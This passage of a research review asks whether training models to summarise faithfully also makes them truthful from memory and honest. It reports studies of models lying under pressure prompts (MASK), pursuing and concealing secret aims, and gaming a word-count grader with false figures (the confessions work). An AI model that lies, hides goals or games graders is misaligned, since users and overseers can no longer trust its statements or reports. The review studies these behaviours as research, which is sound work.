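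How readily a model accepts a statement also depends on the statement's apparent source. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models objected less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to similar ones attributed to a friend. They also objected less when a user was looking for information than when the user asked them to verify a statement, so they sometimes failed to use knowledge they had. Faithfulness training could make models object even less if it taught them to treat every document like a textbook.

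Developers might avoid the problem by training on true and false versions of the same document, rewarding both a faithful summary of each version and a correct answer about the world. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for such pairs, though it studied documents that lack an answer rather than false ones. When documents with answers came from one dataset and documents without them came from another, models could learn to answer or decline based on the dataset. Training on both kinds of document for the same question generally worked better. If true and false documents aren't paired, a model might similarly learn to distrust a style of document instead of checking its claims against what it knows.

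## Whether faithfulness and accuracy from memory go together

Few experiments have trained a model to be faithful to a source and then tested its answers from memory, so some of the evidence has to be indirect. If faithfulness and accuracy from memory had a common cause, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Both kinds of error should also involve similar activity inside the model, and training that changes this activity in summaries could then change answers from memory too.

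### Fifteen models on two tests

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a benchmark suite from Google, tested 15 models from four companies on both abilities.

The Grounding test gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a summary, a rewrite or an answer based only on that document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the document supports the response, and a single unsupported claim fails it. A model also can't score well by saying almost nothing, because the judges fail responses that avoid the request. For example, if asked to summarize the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a model fails if it calls wind energy renewable and clean but with "some challenges too".

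The Parametric test has 2,104 short-answer, closed-book questions, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models probably saw them all in training. But the questions are hard, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five strong open models all got wrong.

The table ranks the models by Grounding score, and all figures are percentages. "Right when it answered" excludes questions the model declined. The last column, which is this reference's own calculation, gives the share of questions a model declined among those it did not get right.

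| Model | Grounding | Parametric, right | Parametric, declined | Right when it answered | Declined when not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 1.9 | 64.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 5.1 | 32.3 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 1.4 | 77.6 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 14.0 | 35.5 | 20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 42.2 | 44 |
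| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 20.4 | 45.1 | 37.2 | 57 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 47.4 | 45 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 7.9 | 63.6 | 19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 48.7 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 17 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 4 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 13 |

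Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on Grounding with 69.9 per cent but answered only 30.7 per cent of the closed-book questions correctly from memory. OpenAI's o3 came second from last on Grounding with 36.2 per cent but answered 57.1 per cent of the closed-book questions correctly.

Cheng and colleagues report no correlation between the two tests. The correlation calculated for this report is 0.33, or 0.28 using only the models' ranks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With 15 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the true relation could be anything from slightly negative to strongly positive.

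Even this weak correlation depends heavily on o4 mini and Grok 4 Fast, which did badly on both tests. Without them it falls to about 0.1. It isn't fair to exclude models after seeing their scores, but doing so shows how little pattern there is among the other 13.

On the other hand, the Grounding judges are noisy, and noise tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is. On 320 responses that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5 72 per cent. People had accepted about 79 per cent of these responses, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often. Such a judge would catch no bad responses, though, and Cheng and colleagues chose the judges for a balance between recognising good responses and catching bad ones. Models also tend to favour their own writing when judging, and the four highest Grounding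 scores all went to models from Google and OpenAI, which made these two judges.

### Knowing more and declining more

A correlation between the two scores would not show that training for one improves the other, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast are lighter versions of other models in the table. Each scored between 32 and 43 points below its larger version on the closed-book questions, but only 4 to 12 points below it on Grounding. A small model probably stores fewer facts but can still read a document fairly well. Because larger size raises both scores, they would be somewhat correlated even if faithfulness and truthfulness were otherwise unrelated.

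Differences in knowledge between models could also hide a real effect. If faithfulness training made a model slightly more careful when answering from memory and so raised its score by a few points, the gain would be invisible among closed-book scores that range from 16 to 76 per cent.

Accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer is a closer measure of truthfulness, because it doesn't penalise the model for admitting ignorance. Its correlation with Grounding is somewhat higher, at 0.45, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, but the correlation again drops to about 0.1 without o4 mini and Grok 4 Fast. The measure also still depends a good deal on knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score although it almost never declines to answer.

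The last column of the table shows how often each model declined to answer the questions it failed to get right. Counting only these questions removes more of the effect of knowledge. The correlation between this rate and the Grounding score is about 0.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most faithful model, declined 5 per cent of these questions, while GPT-5 mini, which has a middling Grounding score, declined 80 per cent. If learning to leave unsupported claims out of a summary also taught models to withhold guesses, the models with the best Grounding scores should have declined most often.

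Company policy seems to explain more. All three Google models declined 7 per cent or less of the questions they didn't answer correctly, and all four Anthropic models declined at least 20 per cent. Models from one company share much of their data and training methods, so the 15 models are not independent cases and the confidence intervals above are too narrow.

Comparing related models avoids some of these problems. GPT-5 and o3 have nearly the same closed-book accuracy, but GPT-5's Grounding score is almost twice as high, and its share of wrong or unclear answers from memory is 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for o3. We would expect this if faithfulness training made a model more truthful. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, however, the Grounding score fell by 5 points while the share of wrong or unclear answers from memory fell from 35 to 22 per cent, mostly because the newer model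 knew more. Both companies changed more than one thing between models, so neither pair can isolate the effect of faithfulness training.

### How a probe works

Researchers can also look for a common cause inside a single model, using probes like those with which Newman and colleagues selected true claims for training. As a model reads or writes, it recalculates in every layer the row of several thousand numbers that represents each token. A typical probe takes one such row and computes a weighted sum:

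score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The numbers h₁ to hₙ come from the model. Without changing the model, researchers fit the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b on labelled examples so that correct answers get positive scores and incorrect ones get negative scores. The weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, and the probe measures how far a piece of text lies along it.

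Researchers could train a probe on summaries to separate supported statements from unsupported ones, then apply it to answers the model gives from memory. If the probe picks out the false answers, the model represents both kinds of error in a similar way. Training the model to use this signal when summarising might then also affect its answers from memory. If the probe fails, the third premise loses one plausible mechanism, but training could still have a broad effect in other ways, such as by making the model imitate a more scrupulous character.

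### Probes that fail on new tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on ten datasets covering trivia, mathematics, film reviews and other tasks. The probes used the model's activity at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, because the signal was usually strongest there.

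Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models answered HotpotQA questions both from memory and with Wikipedia documents in the prompt, so the two conditions can be compared. For the chat version of Mistral, a probe fitted on the same kind of data it was tested on scored 0.85 on answers from memory and 0.75 on answers with documents. Both kinds of error can therefore be detected from the model's activity, though less reliably when there is a source.

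Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most scored above 0.5, but a much simpler method, based only on how strongly the model favoured the words of its answer, usually did as well or better. The apparent transfer between tasks may therefore have reflected the model's confidence in its answers rather than a general representation of truth.

The probes did carry over within some groups of similar tasks. The paper names two such groups, questions answered from memory and common-sense reasoning, and neither includes the two datasets with documents. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" ways of representing truth. If so, faithfulness training could strengthen the model's use of one signal without changing the signal for questions answered from memory.

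### A direction that works on both

Each of those probes was trained on a single dataset and may have learned that dataset's peculiarities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, began by reproducing this problem with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA. It classified 82 per cent of that benchmark's answers correctly but averaged 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50.

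They then fitted a probe on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. They tested it on closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completion, none of which it was fitted on. The probe was simple. Its direction is the average activity on correct examples minus the average activity on incorrect ones. The next table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of asking the same model whether the text was correct.

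| Test | Llama 2 7B, probe | Llama 2 7B, asked | Mistral 7B, probe | Mistral 7B, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (closed-book) | 58.5 | 56.8 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 71.9 | 69.9 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| SciQ (closed-book) | 82.6 | 81.7 | 87.4 | 79.4 |
| XSum (summaries) | 75.8 | 67.0 | 84.6 | 61.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 71.4 | 66.0 | 81.7 | 53.0 |

A single direction in the model's activations separated good summaries from bad ones and true closed-book answers from false ones, though it was fitted on neither task. This is the best evidence that faithfulness and accuracy from memory have something in common inside the model. Variety in the probes' training data mattered far more than quantity. Probes trained on only ten examples from each dataset did about as well as those trained on 800.

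The experiment is artificial in that the models read errors they had not written. For most tasks without ready-made wrong answers, including summarisation, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing false ones. Some of a probe's accuracy could therefore come from detecting GPT-4's style. Faithfulness training has to prevent the model's own errors, which the model may not recognise as readily.

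Most of the signals that distinguish good summaries from bad ones also seem to be specific to the dataset. A second type of probe classified 64 per cent of the XSum examples correctly when its training data contained no summaries, and 90 per cent when the researchers added examples from every test dataset, including XSum. On TriviaQA the same change raised accuracy only from 71 to 75 per cent. Faithfulness training uses large numbers of summaries from one or two datasets, so it may well act on the signals specific to those datasets.

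*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile the two results. It finds that a probe fitted on one kind of truth often fails on another, but that fitting on all of them together recovers a direction that works for every kind. Narrow training data isn't enough to identify that direction. Faithful summaries are narrow in this sense, which counts against the third premise. A developer who wanted faithfulness training to generalize would probably do better to mix in many other tasks.

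### Signals within tasks that have a source

Newer work suggests that, when the document is still supplied, a signal of faithfulness transfers well between very similar tasks. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a probe trained to tell whether a document's last sentence was supported by the preceding text lost little accuracy when moved between CNN/Daily Mail and XSum.

Transfer between less similar tasks is worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of labelled texts that models wrote from supplied material. The detectors did poorly when transferred from one RAGTruth task to another, or to RAGTruth from SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. The paper concludes that they had learned cues specific to a task or dataset. A detector that doesn't transfer between two sets of questions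 with passages is unlikely to work on questions without passages. These results also fit Jones and colleagues' and Si and colleagues' experiments, in which the effects of training shrank as the tasks became less alike.

A clear signal may be especially hard to find in summaries. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), which also uses RAGTruth, detection worked less well on summarisation than on any other type of task.

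### What the signal compares

The probes in *Grounding Probes* use the activity of a second model, the observer, which reads the document and the finished text. They don't use the activity of the model that wrote the text, so they can detect an unsupported statement without access to the writing model's knowledge or confidence. They must therefore be detecting a mismatch between the two texts as the observer reads them.

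Observers can detect errors in text written from memory too. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes fitted on one model's text worked well on text by other models. A probe for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did almost equally well whether its training examples came from that model or from a Llama model a third of the size. According to the paper, this suggests that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text. Probes on larger models were consistently better, perhaps because larger models store more facts to check a statement against.

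A model summarising the Ostley item can check a statement against the text, but a model answering a question about *Frankenstein* can check its answer only against memory. Models might represent the results of both checks similarly, as a general signal that something is wrong, which would explain why Liu and colleagues' direction worked on both tasks. But the checks use different information, so training could improve one without affecting the other.

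### Attention and the two kinds of error

A model's attention shows more directly which information it draws on. Each layer contains attention heads, which assign weights to the earlier tokens every time the model writes a new one. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on the head's output. A model that gives little weight to the document while writing a summary may be relying on memory instead.

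In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested whether the same methods detect both the errors models make from memory and those they make when given a source text. They studied six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For errors from memory, they used questions about Wikipedia topics and requests for information about things that don't exist. For errors with a source text, they used passages that lack the answer, contradict well-known facts or contradict themselves.

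One method, semantic entropy, asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Another follows the model's confidence from token to token within a single answer:

cₜ = α × pₜ + (1 − α) × aₜ × cₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t, and cₜ₋₁ is the confidence carried over from the previous token. In the original version, aₜ is the new token's attention to the previous one. Hajji and colleagues also tried the average attention to the whole prompt, which includes any supplied passage. α sets the balance between the two terms. Low confidence over the answer counts as a sign of error.

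Semantic entropy was the best detector of closed-book errors but did poorly on errors made when the model had a source. On passages that contradict themselves, it scored 0.47 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the scale Orgad and colleagues used, slightly worse than chance. The version with attention to the prompt scored 0.72. This is probably because a model with no memory of a fact invents a different answer each time, whereas a misleading passage leads it to the same wrong answer repeatedly.

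This suggests that the two kinds of error arise differently, and it agrees with Agnimo and colleagues' finding that the best way to estimate uncertainty changes with the setting. But the result is weaker evidence about attention to the document than it seems, because the original version, which uses only the previous token and not the document, already scored 0.71 on the same test. Hajji and colleagues also chose α to maximise performance on the benchmarks they report, which favours the attention methods. Those methods did reasonably well on closed-book errors too, so the two kinds of error aren't completely separate.

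For training, the difference in consistency matters more than the difference in attention. If a model's answers to a prompt vary, some will probably be right or say that the model doesn't know, and reinforcement learning can favour those, but it has no better answer to favour if they all contain the same mistake. Training a model to correct one kind of error may therefore do little to correct the other.

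### Detecting an error and avoiding it

Even a signal that tracked both kinds of error perfectly would not prevent either. Hajji and colleagues looked at Mistral 7B's answers to questions about passages that lacked the answer. The attention measure showed lower confidence than when the passage contained the answer, but the model answered anyway. Its average correctness score was 0.27, compared with 0.86 on the answerable questions.

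Orgad and colleagues found a similar gap in answers from memory. They had Mistral answer each question 30 times and used a probe of the model's activity to choose among the answers. The probe could often find the right answer even when the model usually gave a wrong one, and for some types of question this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The model's activity contained information about which answer was right, but it had too little influence on what the model wrote.

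This is encouraging because it means that training could make models more truthful without supplying new facts, by strengthening the link between a signal the model already has and the words it produces. Faithfulness training presumably does something like this for the comparison between a summary and its document. The third premise claims that it also strengthens the link for memories, but probing a model that hasn't had faithfulness training can't test that claim.

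Training can at least make a general signal clearer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on their 41 datasets to judge whether texts were correct, then applied the direction they had found before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 70 to 74 per cent, even though they had not adjusted it to the new model. But their training used direct labels of correctness across many tasks, whereas a consistency checker labels only whether a text agrees with a document.

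## From fewer false statements to honesty

The fourth premise, which concerns honesty, would need separate support even if faithfulness training made models more accurate from memory. Better knowledge fixes errors caused by ignorance, and closer reading fixes summaries that misreport their source, but neither changes how a model responds when it has learned the right date and a user insists on a wrong one.

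### Summaries give a model no reason to deceive

A user who asks for a summary of the Ostley item wants a faithful one, the checker rewards it, and nobody gains from a false report that the library has closed. Suppose two models summarise equally well, but one would lie if an employer told it to. Both earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour the honest model. To reward honesty, the training would need examples in which a lie would be useful, such as one where a council wants to hide how far its repairs went over budget.

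There are two partial exceptions, and neither supports the argument for transfer. If the article contains an error that the model recognises, the checker rewards the model for repeating it. And if the checker is weak, an unfaithful summary can get the same reward as a faithful one. For example, Roit and colleagues' classifier approved a summary that gave a dead boy the wrong age. The model had probably made a mistake, but a deliberate deception would have received the same reward.

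### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what models believe with what they say under pressure, using 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a fact that people can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
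2. In a separate conversation, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
3. Another language model works out what each reply claims.
4. A program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief, which measures honesty, and the belief with the truth, which measures accuracy.

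A claim that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. MASK records evasive replies and missing beliefs separately. The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150 examples. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases, so the model could usually recognise its own lies.

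The table shows some of the results, in per cent. The last column is what remains after the honest answers and the lies.

| Model | Correct beliefs | Honest under pressure | Lies | Evades or has no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 27.1 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 |
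| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o lied far more often. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores, measured as the share of examples without a lie (−0.60).

The fall in honesty with scale is less clear than the rise in accuracy, because a small model often has no stable belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B gets an honesty score of 86.9, higher than Claude's 73.4, although it gave an honest answer in only 13.9 per cent of cases. Lies and honest answers both became more common between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and lies rose from 56 to 62 per cent of the two combined. Ren and colleagues found a weaker correlation between scale and honesty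 when they left out examples where the model had no belief. The correlation disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a lie in any run. Scale therefore makes models more accurate without making them more honest, but whether it makes them less honest is uncertain.

The scoring rule also matters when testing faithfulness training, because a model that had only become more evasive would get a higher honesty score without telling the truth more often.

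One type of MASK example closely resembles a task with a source. The system message supplies some facts and encourages the model to tell the user something different. For example, it might contain the Ostley item and tell the model to protect the council's reputation. A resident then asks whether the repairs stayed within budget. A model that answers "yes" is both unfaithful to the item and dishonest. If faithfulness training improves honesty anywhere, it should do so here, because staying close to the text leads to the honest answer. Of the 1,000 public examples, 274 are of this type, so researchers could easily score them separately.

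### Results for newer models

Honesty scores for newer models vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45 per cent for its own programming model and 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists 95.4 per cent for that model and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's project, describes tests of seven newer models. Accuracy still rises with computation, and most of the models fit the earlier pattern, in which honesty falls as computation rises. Two are much more honest than that pattern predicts, and they are also among the most accurate. A model can therefore be both highly accurate and highly honest, but the comparison doesn't show what made those two honest.

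Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from the test itself. According to Scale Labs, people wrote the pressure prompts to catch particular models of the time, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later models may be harder to catch with the same prompts. Reports may also differ in how they count evasive answers.

A model's honesty can also change without further training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that shifting the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B in directions associated with honesty while the model wrote raised its MASK score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 per cent. The gains were largest on well-known facts and on facts supplied in the prompt.

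### Training for honesty itself

Training can make a model more honest outside the situations it practised. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Claude models in five settings where the models tended to lie. One was MASK, in another Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers when a user revealed a harmful purpose, and in the other three the researchers had trained the model to hide something. The most effective training paired honest answers with prompts that encouraged deception but were unrelated to the five settings. Unlike a set of articles and summaries, these examples gave the model a reason to lie. The training raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65 per cent.

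*Spilling the Beans* used much simpler training material. Li and colleagues wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to produce both the answers and the replies.

They tested it on long tasks in which it was given a secret aim and told to keep it confidential. One such aim was to book only American Airlines flights, even when these cost far more. When asked directly, the untrained model never admitted to a secret aim. The trained model nearly always did, and it almost never admitted to an aim it didn't have. It still pursued the secret aims as successfully as before. It also followed system instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's request (61 per cent of the time, down from 72). This may explain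 part of the result, because the order to keep the aim secret was such an instruction, though Li and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause.

In one variation, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, not on the false answers, and it no longer revealed the content of any secret aim. They suggest that learning to give false answers had made the model less honest on these questions, so the admissions had something to correct. In another variation, training on the false answers alone did cut the accuracy of the model's admissions from 99 to 72 per cent. If a model is already honest when it summarises an article, faithfulness training would have no such dishonesty to correct.

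The other variation used hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the wider effect disappeared when the admissions matched the facts but not the model's belief, and much of it returned when they matched the belief but not the facts. The model had therefore mainly learned a general habit of reporting its own beliefs, which a consistency checker does not take into account.

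### Which mistakes should a model admit?

Training a model to give false answers has an obvious disadvantage, which Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid in 2026 by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it already made. They asked it many multiple-choice questions ten times each and kept those it got right 40 to 80 per cent of the time. One version of the training used the model's own wrong answers and the other used wrong options it never chose, with the same questions and wording of the admissions in both.

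They compared the two versions on three evaluations:

- **Pressure to conceal.** The researchers put a right or wrong answer in the model's mouth and told it to argue for the answer and hide any mistake. They then asked whether the answer was true. The score is the rate of confession after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones. It was 48 points after training on never-chosen answers and 5 after training on the model's own mistakes, which was no better than the untrained model.
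- **Direct questions about a secret aim.** The model worked as a tutor while secretly trying to get a student's email address or to make the student visit a link. Training on never-chosen answers gave nearly perfect detection of the aim, and training on the model's own mistakes did much worse.
- **Open-ended questions about the aim.** Only the model trained on never-chosen answers reliably revealed it.

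The training that made the model more willing to confess also made it much less likely to give true answers. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the model trained on never-chosen answers was wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the model trained on its own mistakes. The original recipe from *Spilling the Beans* produced an error rate of 43 per cent. Honesty and truthfulness can therefore move in opposite directions.

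Chaurasia and colleagues could not establish why never-chosen answers worked better. A model may believe its own mistakes, so that admitting them doesn't teach it to give up a lie. But the model's frequent and rare mistakes gave nearly the same results. The experiments used only one model and mostly a single training run for each version.

If the result holds more widely, it counts against the fourth premise. Reinforcement learning with a consistency checker corrects the model's own errors, so it resembles the version that spread less. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a LessWrong post, makes a related distinction. Training on false statements may teach a model to deceive, or it may teach it to match questions with false answers that it doesn't regard as deceptive. Training against unsupported details could similarly remove those details without changing how the model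 behaves when it has a reason to lie.

### Confessions

A developer can also reward honesty separately from the quality of the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

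In one example, a user wanted a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote these word counts after its sentences even where they were wrong, apparently to satisfy the grader, and then said in its confession that it had missed the target. Training against a weak judge made such tricks more common in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure.

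Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure covers all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so the share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if it broke them half the time and 44 per cent if it broke them a tenth of the time.

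OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. The training may therefore have taught the model to check its work more thoroughly, whether or not it also made the model more honest. Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Developers could adapt the method to summaries by rewarding a model for listing the statements in its summary that the article doesn't support.

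### A small honest act

The best argument for the fourth premise involves a model learning to admit when it can't answer a question. Suppose a user asks who designed Ostley's library. The architect's name isn't in the item, but the model could easily invent one. If the model's internal activity indicates that the name would be a guess, which probes can sometimes detect, then stating it confidently is close to dishonest. Learning to reply that the name isn't in the item would give the model practice in reporting what it does and doesn't know to someone who wants a different answer. *Spilling the Beans* shows that practice with small admissions can affect much more serious ones.

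Ordinary summarisation provides little of this practice. Questions that a document can't answer and rewards for saying "I don't know", like the one in TruthRL, are more promising. But lies may have too little in common for such practice to carry over. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog cites *Liars' Bench* (2025), in which methods of detecting lies failed to generalise from one type of lie to another.

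*Spilling the Beans* is the closest test of this idea, but its model admitted to giving false answers, not to a gap in a document or in its memory. The results for FaithRL and TruthRL count right, wrong and declined answers, which can't show what a model does when someone wants it to lie. A direct test would run MASK on a model before and after training it to say when a document lacks the answer. If evasive replies became more common but honest ones did not, the model would have learned caution. If honest answers replaced lies, and a control model with the same amount of ordinary training showed no such change, learning to make small admissions would have made the trained model more honest.
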